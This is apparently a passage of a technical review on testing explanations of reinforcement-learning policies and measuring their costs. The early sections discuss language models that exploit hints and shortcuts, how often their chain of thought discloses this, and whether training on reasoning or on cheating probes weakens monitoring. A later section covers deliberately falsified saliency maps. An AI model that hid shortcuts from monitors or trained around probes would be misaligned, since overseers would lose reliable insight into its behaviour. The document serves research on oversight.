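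- **Harder maths, with wrong hints added only after training.** CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy without hints. Both 7-billion-parameter models followed wrong hints about equally often, but after CoT Gradient the hint showed up in the reasoning about 90% of the time when the model followed it.

So the methods often made shortcuts more visible without stopping them. The measures of visibility are fairly loose. In the arithmetic task, reasoning counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hinted number, which is also the correct answer when the hint is right. In the code task, reasoning that includes a draft of the lookup table counts as showing the shortcut, even if it contains no statement that the model is cheating.

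A better test changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. CoT Gradient largely prevented this shift.

### The case for leaving the reasoning untrained

Many developers want to read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, but rewarding reasoning for looking clean can make it less informative. Kirchner and colleagues warn against putting any optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, which is one reason they suggest a separate translator.

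*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* provides some evidence for this view. It reports that models trained only on outcomes were better at acknowledging cues that influenced them than models whose training also scored their reasoning, but cautions that this is a narrow measure of faithfulness.

OpenAI seems to intend to keep the chain of thought away from the automated graders that help set rewards, since it describes exceptions as accidents. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses one such accident in the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. However, one accident that did little measurable harm doesn't show that it would be safe to grade the chain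 of thought deliberately over a sustained period of training.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it stays readable or faithful. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, rewarding only correct answers made the model's solutions unintelligible, and in Jia and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training made models less likely to disclose hints. By contrast, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models does not seem to make their reasoning much harder to monitor. These results may be compatible, because Jia and colleagues used much smaller models and two of their tasks rewarded shortcuts.

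### The case for training on interpretability signals

Supporters of the opposite view argue that ordinary training is riskier because it selects models for outputs that look good, which a model with the wrong goals can also produce. They say training can influence the process behind the outputs only if it uses some measure of that process.

Supporters usually give the example of a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's activations and estimates whether the model is cheating. The trainer subtracts the probe's score from the reward. Suppose that half of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, and the probe flags 95% of those and no honest ones. That leaves 500 honest attempts and 25 dishonest ones unflagged, so about 95% of the attempts that training reinforces are honest. Supporters conclude that training will mostly reduce cheating and only slightly weaken the probe, and they cite early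 experiments that found this.

They defend only some uses of such signals. They agree that training the chain of thought to look nice is a mistake. They also expect a probe to fail if gradient descent can directly change the probe's reading, and accept that a superintelligent model might deliberately defeat it.

The example does not show what happens later in training. If attempts like the 25 the probe missed earn more reward than honest ones, they could become more common, and the probe would not detect the increase.

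The alternative is to keep the probe out of training and use it only to test finished models. Suppose that each training run has a 60% chance of producing a sound model, a 30% chance of a bad model that the probe catches, and a 10% chance of a bad model that it misses. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance of accepting a bad model is

$$\frac{0.10}{1-0.30} \approx 14\%$$

The developer could instead train on the probe's score. If the probe then misses every bad model that remains, this is better than testing only if fewer than 14% of runs produce a bad model. If the 10% of runs whose bad models the probe would have missed anyway stay bad, training has to fix about 26 of the other 30 percentage points. Testing does better in this calculation if each retraining is an independent attempt, but if every run goes wrong in the same way, testing will reject every model.

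An experiment could settle this for a particular signal and task. Researchers would train many models on something like Jia and colleagues' code repairs, where hidden tests help reveal cheating. For half of the models, the probe would affect the reward, and for the other half, it would only decide which finished models to reject. Training on the signal would be better if the accepted models from the first half cheated less often than those from the second, with similar skill and the same total compute.

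The same experiment could replace the probe with a grader that reads the chain of thought. OpenAI has published datasets and code for measuring how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, and using them would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

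## Testing whether the explanation is true of the policy

A saliency map, a named concept or a written chain of thought can look sensible and still be wrong about what the policy does. An engineer can check by randomising the network's weights, covering parts of the observation, changing the game itself, or asking people to use the explanation. It makes sense to run these tests in that order, because the first needs only a short script and the last needs volunteers. Most of the evidence concerns saliency maps, but overwriting a concept or disabling a module is the same kind of test, done inside the network.

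### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design a test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For a policy, the test works as follows.

1. Compute saliency maps for a sample of observations, such as 1,000 frames per game.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the maps again.
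3. Randomise the layer before it as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, compute the rank correlation between the new maps and the originals. It should fall quickly towards zero.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, and that failure led to the objection that Rosynski and colleagues disputed. Methods that roughly multiply the gradient by the image gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals, which someone looking only at the pictures would have missed.

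The outlines can come from the architecture alone. In a network with one convolutional filter followed by ReLU units, the gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units stays the same across an evenly coloured area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random.

This matters for SGQN, which uses guided backpropagation to choose the pixels that its critic should rely on. Its masks may only outline whatever stands out from the plain training background, which in those tasks is mostly the robot. Such masks could still help the agent ignore new backgrounds, but they wouldn't show what it had learned. The early masks would also be less scattered than Bertoin and colleagues assumed, since even an untrained critic's masks would outline the robot. Comparing an untrained critic's masks with the final ones would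 be an easy way to test this. The final masks may be accurate in any case, because the consistency loss trains the critic to rely on the marked pixels.

A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it is correct. Random noise would also pass if it changed whenever the weights did. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that noisy maps can score well for this reason. It also argues that a map can fail without being wrong, because when only the top layers are random, many of the activations below them hardly change, so a clean map can reasonably keep some of its original shape.

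The choice of images also matters, because if a picture contains only one object, almost any method will mark it, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained each network to classify only one of them. Plain and guided backpropagation both marked the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so the case against guided backpropagation is weaker than it looked. Frames that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects are therefore better for testing a policy.

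In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the randomization test on perturbation maps for four agents that learn action values. Most methods passed, but Greydanus and colleagues' blurred-patch map changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. Using black patches instead of blurred ones made little difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of the changes in all the outputs, largely fixed the problem. DIGR's teacher maps also use blurred patches and count changes in every action's probability, so they may have the same weakness.

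### Covering the marked pixels

If a saliency map is right, covering the pixels it marks should affect the agent more than covering others. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this test as the common way to measure whether an explanation fits the agent. For example, an engineer covers the top-scoring 5% of pixels in every frame while the agent plays and records the drop in return. She then covers the same number of low-scoring pixels, which should make little difference.

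She should also cover randomly placed patches of the same size and shape, because a solid black square may disturb a network more than scattered dots do. It helps to record both the return and how often the action changes. In Pong, many changes of action while the ball is far away may not affect the score, but one change just before it arrives can lose the point.

The result can depend heavily on what the program covers the pixels with. Huber and colleagues ran the test in reverse, starting with a fully covered frame and uncovering 84 pixels at a time in order of importance. They measured how quickly the agent's output for its original action rose. The table shows the area under the curve of that output for Pac-Man, where higher is better. "Value" is the action's $Q$, and "advantage" is how much better the action is than the agent's average. SARFA is a method for finding changes specific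 to the chosen action.

| Map | Value, black cover | Value, random cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blurred patches | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

The black-square map scores by far the best on value when the test also uses black, but worse than a random map when the test uses random colours. When Huber and colleagues made the map with grey squares, its score rose to 2.98 with random colours and fell to about the level of a random map with black. A good result may therefore mean only that the map and the test damage the image in the same way. It is safer to test with at least two kinds of cover and to trust the map only if it beats a random one with every kind.

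The table also distinguishes the agent's estimate of its situation from its choice of action. SARFA did best on advantage when parts of the image were covered in black, and Huber and colleagues never saw it highlight the game score, though the other methods regularly did. Like the car counter in Enduro, the score may matter for predicting reward but not for choosing a move, so someone who wants to explain an action should measure the advantage or the action itself.

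Passing the test shows that covering the marked pixels changes the policy's output, but not why those pixels matter. A failure can also mislead, because the agent has never encountered a frame with a covered patch and may react to the patch itself.

### Changing the game itself

Testers can avoid strange images by moving the objects in the game and letting the game draw the new frame. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that explanations drawn from saliency maps need this kind of test, and that researchers rarely run one. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were hard to test at all,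 such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Practice seems to have changed slowly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that studies typically draw maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state what the saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and how it therefore behaves. For example, the map highlights the bricks in Breakout, the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel through them, and it aims the ball there. Writing the claim this way makes it clear what to change in a test. If this claim is true, moving the tunnel sideways should also move the highlighted area.

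A change made to test an explanation must leave intact the concept that the explanation uses. Reflecting the wall of bricks changes the game's state but keeps the tunnel. Blurring the bricks changes only the pixels and may create an image the game could never produce. Teleporting the player to test its response to one enemy also changes its distance from all the others, so the engineer can't tell which change mattered.

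They ran three case studies with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

In Breakout, moving the bricks left made the tunnel less salient, and moving them right made it more salient. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. So the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels, though it may have learned to use a tunnel where its own tunnels usually appeared.

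In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the saliency maps marked the score on the screen almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. They correctly conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. Still, the maps did show that the score mattered to this agent, which few people would have guessed, though not how it mattered.

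The third study concerned the enemies in Amidar, which looked more salient when they came close to the player. Over 1,000 frames there was little sign of this pattern. Atrey and colleagues say that distance and saliency were uncorrelated, although their table shows weak but clearly significant correlations for two of the five enemies, in opposite directions (−0.28 and 0.12). When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.04, so the apparent pattern was probably an accident of that episode.

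These studies mostly measure what happens to the map. For a practical check, it is more direct to record whether the agent's action changes.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate this for explanations in words. They trained three policies with different rewards on Crafter, an open-world game, and had a language model explain the policies' decisions. Their method splits each draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state. If the claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the method can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It then deletes or rewrites any claim that fails.

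A language model, given a separate prompt, turns each explanation into five predictions about what the policy would do in edited situations. The explanation is scored by comparing these predictions with what the policy actually does. The table gives averages over 41 scenarios.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Without checking | 17% | 0.99 |
| Language model reconsiders its own draft | 18% | 0.96 |
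| With claims tested on the policy | 46% | 0.97 |

Asking the model to think again barely helped, and the wrong explanations read as well as the better ones. Testing helped a great deal, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong. The improvement may also be slightly overstated, because the method and the score both rely on editing the state and because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, an explanation that makes a few narrow claims can be easier to get right.

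### Asking people to predict the agent or find a fault

An explanation can be true of the policy and still be useless to its reader. The most convincing studies of usefulness give people a task with a right answer, such as predicting the policy's next action or finding a fault that the researchers planted.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Breakout agent to imitate an expert, and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's most likely action. A second agent got random pixels there, so it had to rely on the rest of the frame. The two agents played so similarly that the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

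They showed videos of both agents to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them. With the maps, the share who correctly said that the second agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, and 67.7% identified the extra pixels as the first agent's main source of information. This is good evidence that a map can help people find a fault, but nobody watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may come from seeing them a second time. The fault was also easy to show on a map, because nothing else happens where the pixels were.

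Predicting actions has been harder. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 people without training in AI to predict which of four objects an agent would attack at 14 points in a simple strategy game. After each prediction, participants saw the answer with saliency maps, bars showing the rewards the agent expected, both, or neither. The researchers then scored each person's description of how the agent worked.

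People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but the effect of seeing saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). However, accuracy at predicting the agent's next move varied a lot from one decision to another, and no group showed signs of improving with practice.

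*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that, on average, people predicted Pac-Man's moves no better with maps marking whole objects than with plain screenshots. But the two groups' predictions differed in some scenes. In one, 75% of the people with screenshots expected Pac-Man to go left, mostly because of a cherry there, while 60% of those with maps expected it to keep going down. A map is most likely to help when the agent does something an ordinary player wouldn't, so a study made up of obvious moves will underestimate its value.

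The number of possible actions also affects the score. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares studies with 4 and 144 possible actions. Random guessing is right 25% of the time with 4 actions and 0.7% of the time with 144. In the larger set, a near miss may show good understanding but still count as wrong.

A user study of a decision tree can easily end up testing whether people can read the tree rather than whether they understand the network it imitates. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), for example, gave 30 people with some training in reinforcement learning a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out the tree's action.

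Planting a fault would also be a good way to judge the training methods. A researcher could plant the same fault in an ordinary policy and in one trained with DIGR or a gradient penalty, show each group of people the maps from only one policy, and compare how many people in each group find the fault.

### When training has optimised the explanation

The tests matter more when the training loss included the explanation, because Anders and colleagues' proof suggests that training could change the explanation without changing what the policy relies on.

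Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this on purpose. They took trained image classifiers and continued training with the loss

$$L_C + \lambda L_F$$

where $L_C$ is the usual classification loss and $L_F$ measures how far the saliency map is from a false one that they had chosen. In one version, the maps highlighted the frame of the picture wherever the object was. In another, the map for "elephant" highlighted a fire engine. Accuracy usually fell by about two percentage points. For example, the ResNet50 classifier went from 76.1% to between 73.0% and 75.9%, depending on the false map.

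DIGR's loss has nearly the same form. Xing and colleagues chose a target map they believed to be true, but the optimisation would work the same way with a false one.

A small example shows which tests would find such a false map. Suppose that a Pong agent's log-odds of moving up depend on the position $u$ of the opponent's paddle, and that in recorded play $u$ is either 0 (low) or 1 (high). Compare an ordinary policy with a retrained one:

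$$h_1(u) = 6u - 3, \qquad h_2(u) = 6(3u^2 - 2u^3) - 3$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ both give −3 at $u=0$ and 3 at $u=1$, so they choose the same actions there. But the slope of $h_1$ is 6 everywhere, while the slope of $h_2$ is $36u(1-u)$, which is zero at both recorded positions. The gradient map of the retrained policy therefore doesn't show the paddle, even though moving the paddle from high to low reduces the probability of the "up" action from 95% to 5%.

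Randomising the weights wouldn't reveal this, because the gradient map still depends on them. Heo and colleagues' results bear this out, since they could falsify Grad-CAM maps although Grad-CAM passes that test. Changing $u$ by a large amount does reveal it, because for any smooth policy

$$h(1) - h(0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h}{\partial u}\,du$$

If the policy acts differently at the two positions, the slope must be large somewhere between them. Training can move the slope away from the recorded observations but can't remove it without changing the actions. An average of the gradient over many altered inputs should therefore be harder to falsify. Heo and colleagues found this for maps averaged over noisy copies of the image. Falsifying those maps lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10 percentage points.

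They also ran a deletion test on 10,000 images. Deleting pixels in the order set by the original network's map harmed the manipulated network about as quickly as it harmed the original, so both seemed to rely on the same parts of the image. Deleting pixels in the order set by the manipulated network's own map did less harm than deleting them at random. An engineer should be suspicious of any map that does worse than a random one in this test.

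Deletion tests could also mislead, because a policy never has to act well on frames with parts removed, and training could shape its response to those frames too. Changing the game is the test that training is least likely to distort. It measures how the policy acts in situations that can occur in play, so training can alter the result only by altering the behaviour the engineer wants to know about.

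Written reasoning raises the same problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when its action depended on its reasoning, which was tested by altering the reasoning and checking whether the action changed. The reward did not make the reasoning measurably more faithful. A likely reason is that most of the measured effect came from the format. A model could earn the reward by reacting to the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever the passage said. Replacing the passage with filler text would show how much of the effect depends on the passage's content.

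### A false map in Pong

The numbers in this example are invented. A Pong agent scores 20 out of 21 on average. Its trainer used a loss on the gradient map, which now puts 75% of its saliency on the ball and 3% on the opponent's paddle. But the agent follows the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues' agents did.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Randomise the output layer | Correlation with the original map falls to 0.08 |
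| Cover the ball | Action changes on 4% of frames, return is 19 |
| Cover a random patch of the same size | Action changes on 4% of frames, return is 19 |
| Cover the opponent's paddle | Action changes on 61% of frames, return is −18 |
| Move the ball in the game | Action changes on 3% of frames |
| Move the opponent's paddle in the game | Action changes on 88% of frames |
| People with the map predict ordinary frames | 80% correct |
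| People with the map predict frames where ball and opponent are far apart | 15% correct |

The map passes the first test, but this shows only that it depends on the policy's weights. Covering the ball affects the agent no more than covering a random patch, which is the first sign that the map may be wrong. Covering the opponent's paddle has a large effect, which suggests that the agent uses the paddle instead, but hiding it might just confuse the agent. Moving the ball and the paddle separately removes that doubt because both stay on the screen.

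The last two rows show how a user study can go wrong. The opponent's paddle is usually level with the ball, so people who believe the map predict the agent's action correctly on most ordinary frames, but for the wrong reason. On frames where the ball is above the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle is below it, they do worse than the 33% they would get by guessing among up, down and stay. Such frames are rare in normal play, so the researcher has to create them or search the recordings for them.

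## Measuring the cost in return, robustness and computing

An explanation can pass all these tests and still come from a policy that gets a lower return, is easier to fool or takes three times as long to train. Most published measurements of these drawbacks come from a few training runs, usually by the people who invented the method. Anyone who wants to know a method's effects on their own task will probably have to measure them.

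### A fair comparison

1. Decide in advance which tasks to use and how to score a run, for example by the final policy's average return over 100 episodes.
2. Tune the ordinary agent and the modified one with the same number of trials, and with the same search ranges for the settings they share.
3. Set the tuning runs aside and train both agents again with fresh random seeds.
4. Report the difference in return with a 95% interval.
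5. Repeat this for several penalty strengths, from zero up to a value that clearly damages the policy.

The scoring rule can decide which agent appears better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) discusses an Atari agent called CURL that seemed to beat an older one, DER. CURL's published score came from a generous rule based on a maximum over several evaluations. Under the same rule, DER scored far above CURL.

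Tuning matters at least as much as the random seed. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained ten algorithms on 114 recorded datasets. In 92% of the combinations they examined, performance varied more between settings, such as learning rates, than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. On robot-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 tuning trials. Their agents learned only from recorded data, so the figures may not apply exactly to agents that generate their own.

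Researchers usually know their own method better than its rivals, so they are likely to tune the methods unequally, even without meaning to. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives advice on dealing with this kind of experimenter bias.

It is better to fix the penalty strength $\lambda$ and tune the other hyperparameters, because tuning software that optimizes only return will tend to pick a $\lambda$ near zero. Ideally, the other hyperparameters are tuned again at each value of $\lambda$, since a penalty may change the best learning rate.

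The final test needs fresh seeds because the best of 30 tuning trials wins partly by luck. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends at least five seeds for tuning and a separate set for the final test. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) goes further, giving every method 30 trials of 20 seeds each, then training 100 new runs per method on three tasks and 50 on a fourth. A smaller version would tune only the ordinary agent and one penalised agent, using 30 trials of five seeds for each, and then train ten fresh runs at each of six penalty strengths, for a total of 360 runs.

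### How many runs, and how to summarise them

Suppose that an agent's return varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10% of its average. With $n$ runs of each agent, the 95% interval for the difference between them is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\times 10\%\times\sqrt{2/n}$$

With five runs of each agent, the interval is about ±12%, so the experiment can't distinguish a method that lowers the return by 5% from one that doesn't lower it at all. Narrowing the interval to ±4% takes about 48 runs of each agent. Many of the results for trees, attention layers and gradient penalties come from three or five runs, so small losses or gains in them are weak evidence.

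To combine several tasks, the returns first need a common scale, and the gap between a random policy and the ordinary agent provides one:

$$\frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{ordinary}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

which is 0 for a policy that acts at random and 1 for the ordinary agent. Plain percentages can mislead badly. For example, *ReShap* reports that a linear copy of a PPO agent kept −258.1% of its return on LunarLander. If a random policy scores −200, the ordinary agent 100 and the modified agent 50, the modified agent has kept 50% of the raw return but 83% of what the ordinary agent learned.

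Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 and 3.00, their mean is 1.05, mostly because of the score of 3.00, while the interquartile mean is 0.90. Researchers can compute a 95% interval by resampling each task's runs with replacement, recomputing the summary, repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results. With only three runs per task, an interval made this way is too narrow.

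The interquartile mean can hide the most important damage a penalty does, which is to make some runs collapse. If one run in five collapses, all the collapsed runs fall in the bottom quarter of scores, which the calculation discards. A *performance profile*, which plots the share of runs that exceed each score, is therefore worth including too, because it would clearly show a fifth of the runs stuck near zero.

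The choice of tasks matters too. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 of their robot-control datasets, the winning algorithm differed from the overall winner about 20% to 25% of the time. Methods for training interpretable policies have mostly been tested on fewer tasks than that.

### A curve instead of a point

A comparison at one penalty strength shows little, because a weaker penalty could barely lower the return and a stronger one could ruin the policy. Plotting return against penalty strength shows where the return starts to fall. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* includes such a curve for the adversarial regulariser on Hopper, the one-legged robot. At the highest strength, the return without an attack was 1,436, against 3,705 for the agent in the main comparison. No strength on the curve made the agent as robust as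 the competing method did, so one badly chosen setting doesn't explain the regulariser's worse result.

The values of $\lambda$ for different methods aren't comparable, so a second plot should show return against a measure of the explanation, such as how often people using it predict the next action. For a decision tree, its size takes the place of $\lambda$. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify a tree one small edit at a time and rerun the edited policy to measure its return and readability. These measurements also provide the curve of return against readability.

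### Why a policy loses return

A modified policy's return can be lower because the penalty conflicts with the reward, because no policy with the chosen structure performs well enough, or because the modified policy copies a teacher imperfectly. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which one is responsible.

| Possible cause | What to train | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
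| The penalty | The same network at several penalty strengths | Return falls as $\lambda$ rises, and recovers when training continues without the penalty |
| The kind of policy | The restricted policy, directly on reward and at several sizes | Even the best policy of that size falls short |
| Copying | An unpenalised copy with the same architecture as the teacher | The copy does worse than the teacher |

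A penalty can also lower the return by disrupting learning, even if it doesn't rule out a good policy. To check for this, the trainer can continue training an already trained network with the penalty added. If the return stays high but training from scratch with the penalty fails, the penalty probably stopped the agent from exploring, and introducing it later in training may fix the problem.

For DIGR, the useful comparison is between the teacher, a student trained by distillation alone and the full DIGR student. Any drop from the teacher to the plain student comes from imperfect copying, and any further drop in the full DIGR student comes from the gradient term. Xing and colleagues already trained plain students for their robustness tests, so the comparison needs no new method.

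The limits of trees are harder to separate from copying errors, because a poor tree may only mean that the training algorithm failed to find a better one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* removes this doubt for small problems by formulating the whole task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables set the input and threshold for each split and the action at each leaf. Other variables represent how often the resulting policy takes each action in each state. The solver maximises the total reward and, given enough time, proves that no better tree of that size exists.

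Directly optimised decision trees with seven splits came close to the best possible policy of any kind in 8 of 13 environments. Trees of limited size that VIPER copied from a teacher did significantly worse, so in those cases the copying lowered the return, rather than the size limit. Part of the reason is that a copied tree uses splits on situations it will never meet. If the teacher can reach a goal by two routes, the copy is trained to reproduce both, while a directly optimised tree can cover only one. Direct optimisation needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, and the solving time can grow exponentially, so it isn't an option for Atari.

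On larger tasks, training a tree directly still puts an upper bound on the return lost by restricting the policy to a tree. On Pendulum, the copied tree of depth five that Marton and colleagues tested scored 1,060 points less than the network. SYMPOL's directly trained trees, which were no larger on average, scored only 132 less. The restriction to trees therefore accounts for at most 132 of the 1,060 points, and at least 928 come from copying.

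The cause of SYMPOL's 298-point loss on LunarLander is less clear. Either small trees are bad at the task or SYMPOL failed to find a good one. In *ReShap*, a logistic-regression copy of the PPO agent kept 99.1% of the return, while a tree kept 81.8%. Landing a spacecraft probably suits the weighted sums of logistic regression better than a tree's separate thresholds.

A copy that chooses its teacher's action more often doesn't necessarily earn more return. On LunarLander with a DQN teacher, *ReShap*'s tree chose the teacher's action on 78.0% of observations and earned 45.6% of the teacher's return, while logistic regression agreed on 73.0% and earned 198.4%. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports a similar result in the Atari game RoadRunner, where a tree agreed with its teacher 54.7% of the time and outscored it. Perhaps these teachers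 made erratic mistakes that a simpler policy couldn't reproduce.

### What a robustness test should include

A policy trained to have small gradients needs attacks that don't depend on its own gradients, because of gradient masking. A reasonable set of tests, all with the same limit $\varepsilon$ on each change where that applies, is:

- **Random noise**, which costs almost nothing and gives a minimum that any real attack should beat.
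- **Direct gradient attacks** such as PGD, to compare with earlier work.
- **Transferred attacks**, built on other agents while the tested policy plays. The other agents should include some trained with the same penalty, since attacks from gradient-penalised classifiers were the hardest to resist.
- **Search without gradients**, for example by trying 100 random changes to each frame and keeping the one that most lowers the probability of the preferred action.
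- **A learned adversary**, described below.
- **Ordinary changes** such as new backgrounds, lighting or object positions. Korkmaz's brightness results show that resistance to small adversarial changes doesn't guarantee resistance to these.

If some games have more altered versions than others, an average over all versions gives those games more weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) avoids this by averaging over the versions of each game first.

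### Learned adversaries

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* freezes the policy $\pi$ under test and trains the adversary, a second network, with reinforcement learning as follows.

1. The adversary observes the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$, clipped so that no entry exceeds $\varepsilon$.
2. The policy receives $s+\Delta$ and chooses an action.
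3. The environment continues from the true state and gives a reward $r$.
4. The adversary receives $-r$, and PPO updates its weights.

The frozen policy is part of the learned adversary's environment, so the adversary doesn't need the policy's gradient. If that gradient is zero at the current observation but large a short distance away, FGSM has no direction to follow. The learned adversary can still find the region where the gradient is large, because it tries various shifts and repeats those that lower the return.

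A learned adversary also plans ahead. It can make a robot lean slightly now so that it falls a second later. The maximum-action-difference attack targets only the current action, and changing that may not do much harm. The table shows some of the results for two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the half-cheetah.

| Robot and agent | No attack | Random noise | Maximum action difference | Learned adversary |
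|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 2,511 |
| Half-cheetah, PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| Half-cheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,028 |

The negative returns mean that the adversary made the ordinary agents run backwards. On Ant, SA-PPO seems completely immune to the maximum-action-difference attack, but the learned adversary cuts its return by 41%. Gradient masking is only one possible explanation, because the older attack also maximizes the change in the agent's actions rather than the loss of return. Either way, DIGR was tested against nothing stronger than the older attack, so its robustness results may be too optimistic.

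SA-PPO's results on half-cheetah also show why a test should report returns as well as the percentage lost. The agent loses only 17% of its return to the learned adversary, but without any attack it gets about half the return of ordinary PPO. The researchers did better by training an agent and an adversary in turn, giving the agent a memory of past observations and keeping a smoothness penalty. That agent scored 6,157 on half-cheetah without an attack and 4,806 under the worst of six kinds of attack.

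Each learned adversary takes a full training run and has its own settings to tune. It can also fail to learn, so the return measured under attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. The robots in these experiments had between 11 and 111 inputs. An adversary for an 84-by-84-pixel game would have to choose 7,056 changes per frame, which is probably much harder to learn.

### Counting the computing

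If an agent spends 60% of its training time in the simulator and 40% on updates, a penalty that doubles the time spent on updates makes training only 40% longer. But the penalised agent may also need more steps to reach the same return, so it is best to plot return against both steps and hours.

The computing total for a method that starts from a teacher should include the teacher's training. If DIGR takes as long as training two policies, a fair comparison is with an ordinary policy trained for the combined time. The total should also include stored saliency maps, concept labels and the extra trials needed to choose $\lambda$. Once the policy is in use, the computing it needs depends on how often somebody needs an explanation.

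### Must a readable policy perform worse?

*Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between a model's performance and the quality of its explanations. But it also cites earlier attention-based policies that matched the baseline in predicting students' performance and were quicker to explain.

Restricting a policy to short decision trees can't raise the best achievable return, because unrestricted policies include every such tree. But it may lower that return little or not at all, since the best policy may be a short tree or close to one. Training also rarely finds the best policy, and the restriction can steer it away from bad ones.

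Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 small policies for 16 environments. These were linear policies, trees, *oblique* trees (whose splits test weighted sums of inputs) and small neural networks. They then rewrote each policy as plain Python, with every sum and comparison written out, and measured how long it took to choose an action and the program's size in bytes. They used the time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

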